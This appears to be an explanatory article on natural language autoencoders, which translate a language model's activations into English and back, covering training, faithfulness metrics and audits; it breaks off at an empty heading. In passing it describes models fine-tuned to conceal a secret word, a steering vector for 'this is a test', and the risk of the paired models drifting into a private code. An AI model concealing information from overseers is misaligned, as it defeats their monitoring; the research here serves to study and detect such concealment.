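# Steering language models by editing text descriptions of their activations

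## Activations, steering, and the idea of an editable description

Steering by edited description changes a language model's behaviour by editing an English description of its internal state. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes each next word from them. Since 2026, researchers have trained pairs of models called natural language autoencoders (NLAs). One model in the pair translates a list into a few short paragraphs of English, and the other translates paragraphs back into a list. A person can therefore change a word in the description, compute the matching change in the numbers, and apply it while the language model runs.

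Editable descriptions interest people who oversee AI systems because they make an adjustment easy to read. Anyone can see that "rabbit" became "mouse", while a change across several thousand numbers is hard to interpret. It is harder to judge whether the English description deserves that much trust.

### What an activation is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, so the vector for the word "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position.

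The residual stream is the running total at a token position. According to *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, it is usually several thousand numbers wide. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run through all the layers.

An activation is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers produces 60,000 activations. An NLA reads one activation at a time, all from the one layer its makers picked.

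### Adding to the stream, and reading from it

Because each layer works by adding to the activation, a researcher can add to it too. Steering means picking a layer and a position and replacing the activation h there with h + v during the forward pass, where v is called a steering vector. The later layers then compute with the sum. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change.

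Finding a good v is most of the work. According to *VERS* (2026), which uses edited explanations to shorten models' reasoning, the usual method is to contrast many examples that show a behaviour with many that don't. Sometimes a single pair of prompts is enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a vector for "this is a test" by subtracting the activations of a control prompt from those of a matched prompt that told the model it was being tested. Both methods require someone to choose the behaviour in advance and then write or collect text that isolates it.

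The oldest common tool for reading activations is the probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on them to detect one property, such as whether a film review is positive. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and it revealed many kinds of information in activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

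A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without anyone having to name a property beforehand. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A person or another model then labels a direction by looking at the texts that activate it most and guessing what they have in common.

An autoencoder uses one network to compress an input into a restricted code and another to rebuild the input from that code. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt input and the original. In an NLA, a newer kind of autoencoder, the code is ordinary English.

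### The editing loop

An NLA consists of a verbalizer, which takes an activation and writes a text about it, and a reconstructor, which takes a text and produces an activation. The literature calls the text an explanation, a word that should not be taken to mean the text is true. Both halves start as copies of the language model under study. That model itself, the target model, stays frozen while the pair trains. Steering with the pair takes four steps:

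1. Take an activation from the target model and have the verbalizer write an explanation of it.
2. Edit the explanation.
3. Run the original and the edited explanation through the reconstructor, which gives two vectors.
4. Subtract the original's vector from the edited one's, scale the difference, and add it to the target model's activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit" that the model had not yet written. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", and added the resulting vector at that one position. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

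The method reconstructs an activation from the original explanation as well as the edited one, even though the true activation is available, because reconstruction is imperfect. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share and ideally leaves only what the edit changed. The user needs an explanation that mentions the thing to be altered, but no labelled examples.

### How models came to describe activations

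Before 2024, tools that turned activations into words mostly produced single words. The logit lens, from 2020, applies the model's final output step to an activation from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. These tokens give some indication of what the model will predict, but a list of thirty tokens is a poor description of the activation.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to describe its activations. The method takes a word's activation from one prompt, inserts it at the X in a separate prompt such as "Tell me facts about X", and lets the model continue. Repeating this with activations from different layers shows how the model's interpretation of a name changes. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", the earliest layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, later ones the Great Depression, and still later ones the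 Macedonian king. The method needs no training. As with every later method, though, the computation after the insertion can add information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the activation held all of it.

Two months later, in *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) did much the same. They inserted an activation as a message and asked the model to summarise or repeat "the previous message". On TextWorld, a generator of text-based games, their readings recovered 60% to 80% of the information about the state of objects, about as much as a probe fitted to 100 examples. If the output reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may hold only the mountain, and the model may have added the tourism. To identify such additions, they scored each word by how much more probable the inserted activation made it.

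*SelfIE* also includes an early method for controlling a model through text descriptions. Chen and colleagues chose a target explanation, took a vector that the model decoded into that explanation, and adjusted one layer's weights until the layer produced that vector. The method had no general way to turn a new sentence into a vector, and it changed the model permanently rather than changing a single forward pass.

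Language models aren't normally trained to take their own middle-layer activations as input, and training them to interpret these activations helps a great deal. In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a decoder to answer questions about activations, using conversations in which a hidden instruction (such as to talk like a pirate) determined the right answers. They also used the decoder for steering, by writing a question with the answer they wanted and following the gradient towards that answer.

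In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) expanded the training to about a million examples, adding yes/no classification and the prediction of neighbouring text. One of their tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

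As descriptions of activations became more fluent, they also drew more suspicion. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the descriptions convey anything beyond what anyone could get from the input text. Anthropic raised a related worry in its own post on the oracles. Suppose a model has registered several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle might infer this from the facts itself and report it as the model's conclusion. To limit such inferences, the design in *Predictive Concept Decoders* first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the part that answers questions sees only that list.

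Fewer methods went in the other direction, from text to activations. EleutherAI, a research group, proposed using written interpretations of a sparse autoencoder's directions to simulate how strongly each one fires, then patching the simulated values back into the model. The HyperSteer system mapped written prompts directly to steering vectors.

Question-answering readers all need training data with known answers. Adding a writer, which rebuilds the activation from the reader's text alone, removes this requirement, because comparing the rebuilt activation with the original checks the text without labels. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed this kind of architecture in 2023, before any of the describing methods above, and called it a Consistency Lens. The Anthropic paper's acknowledgements mention the proposal.

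Two working versions then appeared independently in 2026. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, borrowed the principle from machine translation that a sentence translated into another language and back should end up close to the original. Chalnev trained the pair on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method on three Claude models, learned of Chalnev's work while writing up their own, and published in May 2026 under the name now used for the method. They also released trained pairs for open models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe Neuronpedia, a site where anyone can run two of these pairs, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

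### Three things "faithful" can mean

Asked whether the round trip from activation to text and back is faithful, a researcher might answer any of these questions:

- Does the vector come back?
- Are the sentences true?
- Does changing the sentences change behaviour in the way they say?

Writers on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use "faithful" in different senses. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that people judge an explanation's faithfulness by reconstruction quality. The paper itself applies the word only to individual claims that are true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly leaves out whether they describe the model's later computation. For Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, faithfulness depends on that later computation. They call an explanation faithful when the role it gives to a state is the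 role the state actually plays in producing the output.

Recovery of the vector is the easiest thing to measure, because it compares numbers with numbers, and it is what training rewards. But a description can recover the vector and still be wrong about the text. Chalnev turned each description back into a vector and found that its nearest match in a pool of 1,000 activations was the right one 95.7% of the time. Yet where the text had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had a Sarah giving away marbles. A female character handing over countable objects was apparently close enough to identify the vector. Chalnev called the outputs "usually guesses about the context surrounding the activation". A description can also be true but too vague to rebuild the vector, such as "this is English prose about an animal".

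Some claims in an explanation are easier to check than others. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that explanations invent details and notes that a reader can catch these by looking at the original text. Claims about the model's internal reasoning can't be checked this way. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The quoted words may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the state. Replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) similarly distinguishes between identifying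 which activation a text describes, which is all that NLA training rewards, and telling a true account of that activation from a close but false one.

The question about behaviour calls for an experiment on the target model. An experiment that predates NLAs sets a good standard. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced its answer, "Austin", through an internal feature for Texas. When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested their claim about what the internal state was doing, because the answer might not have changed as predicted. Researchers can test an edited explanation the same way, as in the rhyming mouse example.

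An edit that steers the model as intended still doesn't show that the original description was true. Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector built from an edit carries the edit's content, so the model may react to it much as it would to an extra line in its prompt. Failed edits are also hard to interpret. In the half of cases where the edit did not produce the intended rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, so editing even an accurate explanation could have only a weak effect.

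False sentences in an explanation matter more for some uses than for others. Someone who only wants a model to stop rambling can accept them if the edit works and does no other damage. An overseer who keeps the edited explanation as a record of what was done to the model, and why, also needs its sentences to be true.

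## The two translators and how they are trained

Training rewards an NLA only for reconstruction, not for readability. Its explanations are readable mainly because both models first train on summaries written by Claude, and because a penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style while the two models learn to reconstruct activations.

### From activation to text

The verbalizer is a complete copy of the target model that works from a fixed prompt. In the prompt, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address the model as a "meticulous AI researcher" investigating vectors from a language model, tell it that a vector appears between two tags labelled "concept", and ask it for an explanation in four or five short snippets. A placeholder token sits between the tags, and the software replaces that token's embedding with the activation. This is possible because both are lists of the same number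 of values. The copy then processes the activation as though it were a word in the prompt.

The verbalizer never receives the text the target model was processing, so everything in its explanation comes from either the activation or the verbalizer's own guesses.

The translator that turns activations into text writes its explanation one token at a time. It samples at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability the model assigns to it, so two runs on the same activation can give different texts.

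Activation vectors vary in length, so the software rescales each one to a standard length before inserting it. The choice of length matters a lot, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use one much larger than that of a typical embedding. They suspect, though they have not studied this closely, that a long vector passes through the copy's early layers almost unchanged and so reaches the depth where the copy's weights can interpret it.

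To find a good length, they tried a range of values and trained the verbalizer twice at each, once on activations paired with the right summaries and once on randomised pairs. If information from the activation reaches the verbalizer, the correctly paired run should finish with a clearly lower error. They picked the length with the widest gap. From these sweeps they also derived a rule of thumb of using the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, so that three quarters of real activations are shorter than the inserted vector.

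Anyone who downloads a pair has to repeat this step exactly. *nla phi4 universal av v2*, the model card for an independent pair built on the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, specifies a vector length of 150. Multiplying the activation by 150 instead makes it about 130 times too long and ruins the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried passing the activation through a small learned transformation before inserting it. This helped slightly, and they weakly recommend it for future versions.

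A pair usually reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers for the four open pairs that Anthropic released: layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, 32 and 41 for the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, and 53 for Llama 3.3 70B. An explanation can miss a concept that the model represents more clearly at another layer.

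Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rebuilt the method on Qwen3-8B and printed several explanations in full. One describes an activation from a notice about a Korean language programme, which mentions Cornell gift cards for a winner and recognition for students who finish three years of courses. The notice breaks off in a sentence about what the event is meant to "raise awareness of". The explanation opens with a student organisation at UC Berkeley promoting a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. Its middle paragraph is about the writer's wish to publicise Korean studies, and its last quotes "the awareness of" and predicts that Korean culture or language learning will follow.

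The explanation has the topic, the purpose of the notice and the final words right. It also names two universities, and both are wrong.

### From text to activation

The reconstructor is also a copy of the target model, but it ends at the layer the pair reads. It only needs to produce a vector from that layer, so it omits the layers above and the final step that turns a vector into next-word scores. Its prompt consists of the words "Summary of the following text", the explanation between tags, and an opening tag for a summary, with no summary after it.

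The software takes the vector at the last token of this prompt. In a language model of this kind, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last one can reflect the whole explanation. A learned affine map, which multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, then turns the last token's vector into the reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld explain why the extra map is necessary. The vector at the end of the prompt is the state of a model that has just processed a description, but the reconstructor has to produce the state of a model in the middle of the original text, perhaps halfway through a couplet about a rabbit. These states occupy different regions of the same space, and the affine map takes the first region to the second.

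The reconstructor involves no sampling, so the same text always gives the same vector. It also accepts any text, whether or not the verbalizer wrote it, which makes editing possible.

The reconstructor may produce a poor vector from text that looks nothing like the verbalizer's output. Lin and Chanin gave it ordinary labels for directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and compared each resulting vector with the direction itself. The match was almost always very poor. The test is harsh because a dictionary direction is only one part of an activation, and they suspect that their test contains a conceptual error. Even so, the result is a reason to edit an existing explanation lightly rather than write a new one.

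### The warm start on Claude's summaries

Two unmodified copies of the target model are a bad starting point because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it produces nonsense. In early experiments that began with reconstruction training, some runs started producing garbled text even as their reconstruction scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a supervised stage, which they call a warm start.

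The researchers cut passages of text at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token of each. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize each passage by listing the four or five features that matter most to a language model predicting what comes next. They told Claude to concentrate on what the model must be "thinking about" where the passage stops, and suggested kinds of feature to consider, such as an unclosed parenthesis, a list with only two of its three promised items, or a speaker interrupted mid-sentence. The last feature always had to concern the very end of the passage.

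One passage describes a purge of officials at the Korean court in 1519 and stops mid-name, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary begins with the need to complete the dynasty's name. It then covers the move to the next day's cabinet meeting, the formal chronicle style and the likelihood of quoted dialogue, and ends by returning to the unfinished word.

These summaries were used to train both translators. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from its activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

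Claude saw only the passage, not the activation, so its summary is a guess about what a model would represent at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because they wanted the verbalizer to start out writing roughly the kind of text it would later need. They acknowledge that this builds unknown biases into the explanations. To limit these, they used mostly ordinary text rather than conversations with an assistant, so that Claude would have no assistant's motives to speculate about. They did not study how well this worked. Later experiments replaced the summaries with deliberately false ones to test how much this stage determines what the trained pair writes.

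Claude wrote its summaries as short paragraphs with topic headings, and the verbalizers still use that form at the end of training. Lin and Chanin report that the verbalizers on Neuronpedia write three paragraphs, the first two about the wider context and the last about the token itself. The prompt required much the same of the final feature in Claude's summaries. When an explanation sounds like someone reporting on a train of thought, at least some of that tone comes from the prompt.

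A warm start can use data other than summaries. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev warmed up the describing model on about 50,000 examples, which mixed questions about a model's behaviour with exercises in predicting the text around an activation. Bazzani and Mossing kept the summaries but had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write them, for five positions in each of 100,000 web documents. Each summary gave only two or three features.

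### Joint training

After the warm start the summaries are no longer needed. The two models now train together on activations alone, and the quantity they reduce is the average squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation from the target model, z is a text the verbalizer sampled for h, and R(z) is the vector the reconstructor computes from z. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. E is the average over many activations and many sampled texts.

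Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The inputs are the texts that the verbalizer has just written, and the targets are the true activations. The error changes smoothly as the reconstructor's weights change, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight.

The same calculation fails for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through the text it samples, and text can't change gradually. A slight change to the weights makes "mouse" slightly more probable and "rabbit" slightly less so, but the sampled text still contains one word or the other. There is no text in between for the reconstructor to process, so there is no slope to calculate from the error back through the words. The verbalizer's weights affect the loss only by changing how often each text comes up.

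Reinforcement learning gets round this. The verbalizer writes several texts, the reconstructor's error gives each one a score, and training makes the better texts more probable. The score, or reward, is the negative of the squared distance:

r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

The probability of a text changes smoothly with the verbalizer's weights, so training can use the gradient of that probability even though it can't differentiate through the words themselves. If p(z | h) is the probability that the verbalizer writes z when given h, and r is the reward, then the gradient of the average reward equals the average of r × ∇ log p(z | h). The term ∇ log p(z | h) is the direction in weight space that makes z more likely, so each sampled text contributes a change in that direction, scaled by its reward.

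For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares texts written for the same activation, which matters because some activations are harder to reconstruct than others. Suppose the verbalizer writes four texts for one activation, with errors of 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40 (invented numbers). The text with an error of 0.30 is 0.05 better than the average of 0.35, so training makes it more likely. The text with an error of 0.40 is 0.05 worse, so training makes it less likely. GRPO also divides these differences by the spread within the group, so training still gets a useful signal when the scores are close.

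Chalnev used groups of four texts and ran 4,000 steps. Bazzani and Mossing used groups of eight, with one group for each of 256 activations per round. Over 500 rounds, this produced just over a million texts of at most 150 tokens each.

The reward applies to the whole text, so when a text scores well, every word in it becomes more probable, including any wrong detail, such as the wrong university. Over many samples, a detail that doesn't affect the reconstruction should appear about as often in low-scoring texts as in high-scoring ones. Training therefore does little to remove or correct it, except that the limit on length discourages useless words.

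Both models update on the same batch, but separately. The reconstructor's update doesn't change the verbalizer, and the verbalizer's update uses scores from the reconstructor, which stays fixed during each step. Over thousands of steps, the two still adapt to each other. The verbalizer drifts towards wording that this particular reconstructor handles well, and the reconstructor gets better at handling that wording. Nothing in the training described so far keeps the wording in English.

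A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its original style during training. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, the penalty compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had just after the warm start, so training has to balance better reconstruction against staying close to that style. Bazzani and Mossing gave the penalty a weight of 0.01. Chalnev measured drift from the base model instead of from the warm-started verbalizer.

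The penalty discourages the two models from developing a private code, but doesn't rule one out. It applies to unusual wording, so training can still favor a small departure from ordinary language if it improves accuracy enough. The penalty also doesn't make the descriptions more truthful, because "Berkeley" is as fluent as "Cornell" whichever one is correct.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also took the logarithm of the error in the reward, so that halving a small error raises the reward as much as halving a large one. They did this because Gemma 3 27B occasionally produces activations of enormous length, whose errors outweighed all the others. They later began rescaling every activation before computing the error, which solved that problem by itself, but they kept the logarithm. Informal tests suggest that it may do some harm. Without it, training was slower and one group of test scores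 dipped slightly, but the explanations were considerably better written and more coherent at the same reconstruction quality.

A verbalizer could in principle score well by copying the passage, since the reconstructor could then process the same words the target model did. Explanations sometimes quote whole sentences. The Claude pairs can't copy a whole passage, because their explanations stay under 500 tokens and the training passages are longer.

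### Measuring the reconstruction

A squared distance means little by itself. An error of 0.30 would be excellent if activations differed wildly from one another and useless if they were all nearly the same. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) corrects for this by comparing the pair's error with the error of a lazy rival that ignores its input and always answers with the average activation:

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − R(z)‖² / E ‖h − m‖²

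Here m is the average activation, and the denominator is the spread of the activations around it. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always answering with m scores 0, and a pair that does worse scores below 0.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before they compute the error, which makes an example easy to work by hand. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from a real model. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance depends only on the angle between them:

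‖h − R(z)‖² = 2 × (1 − cosine)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the reconstructions have an average cosine of 0.85 with the originals, the error is 2 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.30.

Suppose also that the average activation m has length 0.5. An average of unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, because their opposing components cancel. The spread around m is the average squared length minus the squared length of m, or 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. So FVE = 1 − 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.6.

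In this example, a reconstruction with a cosine of 0.625 would have an FVE of zero, because its error would equal the spread. A reconstruction can therefore be worthless even when its cosine seems high. An FVE of 0.8 would require a cosine of 0.925.

The score also depends on how varied the activations are. If m had length 0.7 instead, the spread would shrink to 0.51, and the same cosine of 0.85 would give an FVE of only about 0.41. So two pairs with equally accurate vectors can get different scores if they have different target models or test texts.

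Rescaling removes a vector's original length from the error, so the reconstructor learns only the direction of an activation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use a different standard length, the square root of the number of entries, with the same effect. Anyone who puts a reconstruction back into the target model for steering therefore has to set its length separately.

### The scores and what they leave out

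The warm start usually brings a pair to an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the pairs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the score. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the model card for the smallest of the released pairs, gives an FVE of 0.752 on a training set that is half chat conversations and half web text. The training data for the Claude pairs was about 95% ordinary text, and the rest was transcripts from earlier Claude models.

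Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation, and it scored 0.64. They compared it with a verbalizer and reconstructor pair that scored about 0.8, where the verbalizer received activations from 12 positions at once. Much of an activation evidently reflects the few words just before it, so an explanation can get much of its score by conveying those words.

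A higher FVE also does not reliably mean a more useful explanation. The pair for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the pairs for two smaller Claude models, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether explanations recover known facts about an activation. The three pairs had different training budgets and target models, so the comparison is rough.

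Bazzani and Mossing have cleaner evidence, because they followed the same pairs through training. They averaged results over twelve runs, with three random starts for each of four recipes. Scores on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, some kept rising, others stalled, and two fell, although the reconstruction reward kept improving. Those two tests measured whether explanations mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had to answer immediately, and whether they indicate the period in which a book was written.

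Training may have pushed out information useful to a reader in favour of information useful to the reconstructor. That trade-off is unavoidable when the number of tokens is limited. Writing quality also declined steadily over training in the Claude pairs. If people will read and edit the descriptions, a checkpoint from before the score peaks may well be better.

### Widening the input

Reading one layer at one position is a severe restriction, which Bazzani and Mossing tried to loosen with a multilayer verbalizer. It receives 28 activations from the same token, one from each of layers 8 through 35, in 28 placeholder slots. It was more sensitive than the original to concepts the researchers had inserted at layer 12, and better at naming secret words that the original pair read more easily from early layers. On the other tests it did about as well as the original or better.

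In another version, a small attention module condenses the activations from all earlier positions into one extra vector, giving the verbalizer 29 slots. This improved the estimates of when a book was written and made little difference elsewhere.

A third verbalizer learned to describe activations averaged over windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens, so that fewer explanations can cover a long transcript. Wider windows made it harder to detect a secret word that showed up mainly at a single token. But signs that the model was making something up, which were present throughout the invented passage, became clearer as the window widened, until it extended past the passage.

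The reconstructor changed much less. In the multilayer and attention versions it still produces a single vector for layer 24, and making it rebuild several layers at once brought no clear benefit. The explanation can therefore draw on much more of the model than an edit can directly change. If a sentence describes something that the verbalizer found only at layer 12, editing that sentence still produces a vector for layer 24. Training also rewarded the verbalizer for including such information only when it helped rebuild that vector.

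### What training costs

For Gemma 3 27B, joint training took a day and a half on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The 576 chip-hours exclude the warm start, which also includes the cost of having Claude write the summaries. Both translators derive from the target model, so larger models need more compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the amount may be prohibitive for the largest ones. Using a finished pair also takes a lot of compute, because it generates around 500 tokens per activation.

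Training a new pair for every update of a model would be expensive, but light updates may not need one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually built their Claude pairs from early snapshots of a model. These pairs also seemed to work on the model after pretraining and on variants branched from it, though the researchers did not check this carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested transfer more carefully by running the four released pairs on versions of the same models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and both Gemma models reconstructed these activations about as well as those of the original models, and somewhat better for Qwen. The Llama pair's FVE fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and by 0.31 on prompts about the secret.

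The original pair was no longer usable on the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been heavily retrained. That model shares its ancestry with the Qwen model above but was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

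## What the round trip keeps and what it loses

On ordinary text, the round trip keeps most of the vector. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 forum post, tested Anthropic's public checkpoints on text held back from training and got an FVE of 0.712. The *VERS* experiments, however, found low scores on activations from models in the middle of reasoning. Even a good score doesn't show which of an explanation's many claims the reconstructor needed, which could be all of them or hardly any.

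### Flipping one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* audits single claims in explanations of ordinary web text, using the released pair for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. A language model listed the salient, specific claims in the explanations. For each claim, a model then rewrote the explanation, replacing that claim with a false alternative and keeping everything else the same. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors. A claim counts as grounded if changing it makes the reconstruction clearly worse.

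The audit measured reconstruction on its own scale:

r = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos is the cosine between an activation and its reconstruction, after centring, and floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other texts. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unedited explanations averaged 0.84. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports a different measure, FVE, which is 0.752 for the same pair.

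Changing a claim lowered r by more than 0.05 for 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. The 95% intervals are narrow (1.5% to 2.9% for the 0.05 threshold), so sampling error can't explain the result.

One judge model produced valid edits only 68.4% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote neighbouring material, which made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. The reported figures come from a different judge, Gemma-4-12B, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

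More seriously, the test misses a lot. A control experiment added candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by reconstruction, and it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If claim flips missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% rather than 2.1%. This correction is rough because the control was a different task, but it suggests that the true share is at least about 2% and still small.

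Flipping one claim at a time also can't detect claims that support each other. Suppose an explanation mentions Bing Maps, Redmond and a page for developers. Replacing Redmond with Austin would barely change the reconstruction, because the other two details still suggest Microsoft.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a test that changed all the specifics together. The author trained a pair on Qwen 3.6-27B, then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways. The first rewrite swapped every name, number and quotation for another of roughly the same kind, and the second kept these but changed the topics and style. Swapping the specifics lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while changing the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. On Anthropic's public checkpoints, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103. In one example, changing Bing Maps to Stripe Payment and Redmond to Austin lowered the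 FVE by 0.89, while redescribing the geospatial material as an accounting scenario lowered it by 0.003.

The two results are compatible, though they appear opposed, because the details matter a great deal together even if no single detail matters much. A wrong name can also help the reconstructor by conveying the topic. "Bing Maps", for example, indicates that the text concerns online mapping, even if the text never mentions Bing. This is relevant because the author found that about 90% of the specifics were unsupported. The swap also changed the quotations, which often include the last words before the activation, and those words matter more than almost anything else.

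The claim-flipping audit suggests that a good score is almost no evidence for any particular name or number in the explanation, but this isn't enough to conclude that only the theme matters.

### Why a paraphrase survives

Explanations keep most of their score when they are reworded. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, paraphrased explanations kept 89% and explanations with synonyms substituted kept 83%. Masking the function words, such as "the" and "of", left 85% of the score, while masking the content words left 4%.

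The reconstructor's layers turn words into vectors that reflect their meaning in context. "A medieval tavern scene" and "a scene at an inn in the Middle Ages" should therefore produce similar states at the end of the prompt, which the affine map turns into similar reconstructions. A language model can still interpret an explanation without function words, but masking the content words removes the subject matter. Masking function words did almost no harm, so the act of masking can't explain the damage from masking content words.

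Shuffling all the words left 37%, so the explanation isn't just a collection of topical terms either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rearranging whole bullet points or translating the explanation into French lost little, but compressing it into two or three sentences lost a lot. A summary that short keeps the theme but drops the details, which again suggests that the details matter collectively.

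In one control, the reconstructor of the Qwen2.5-7B pair received the original text instead of an explanation, and r was only 0.27, even though that text had produced the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* takes this as evidence that explanations carry much more than a restatement of the input, and attributes only a minor part of the gap to the reconstructor's specialisation in text that looks like explanations. The specialisation may matter more than that, because in another experiment a reconstructor whose warm start used the last 64 tokens of each text instead of a summary reached an FVE of 0.81 from those tokens alone.

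Some details are missing from the explanation because the activation hardly contains them. If a verbalizer names a city in such a case, the activation provides little evidence for that choice. Probes in the claim-flipping study scored about 6% at recovering specific facts about the input from a single activation and about 18% at recovering its gist, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Averaging activations over many positions raised the gist score to about 50%. The score for specific facts was the same at every layer from 16 to 27.

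### The last paragraph does most of the work

Explanations from the open pairs end with a paragraph about the final token because the warm-start prompt required one. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a 2026 forum post, tested how much this paragraph contributes to reconstruction. Its author used the Gemma 3 12B pair to explain 20,000 random tokens from ordinary text and 20,000 from chats, then deleted paragraphs before running the reconstructor. Deleting only the third paragraph, the one about the final token, made the error much larger, while deleting the first two together did fairly little harm. Replacing a paragraph with one from another explanation was consistently worse than deleting it.

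This makes sense because much of an activation reflects the words just before it. The opening paragraphs are also formulaic. About 80% of the chat explanations start with the word "Structured", which can't help much in distinguishing one chat from another.

A later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B kept only the last paragraph of each of Claude's warm-start summaries, which comments on the final token and what should come next. The pair warm-started on these paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67 after only 540 training steps, compared with 0.70 for a control pair warm-started on complete summaries. These comments alone were therefore enough to reach nearly the same score as the control.

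The pattern may not hold everywhere, because *NLA Thought Anchors*, which studies whether explanations contain the answer a model is about to give, found that the first sentence mattered most for reconstruction. The warm-start prompt may account for some of the difference. Under that prompt, Claude was to start with the features most important for predicting the next tokens and finish with the final token. Information about what comes next could therefore appear at the start, at the end, or at both, as in Claude's summary of the Korean chronicle.

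When someone edits an explanation, changing a sentence about the general theme may hardly move the reconstructed vector, even if that sentence is the most interesting one to a human. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in every paragraph of the explanation, including the one about the final token.

### Where a probe beats the text

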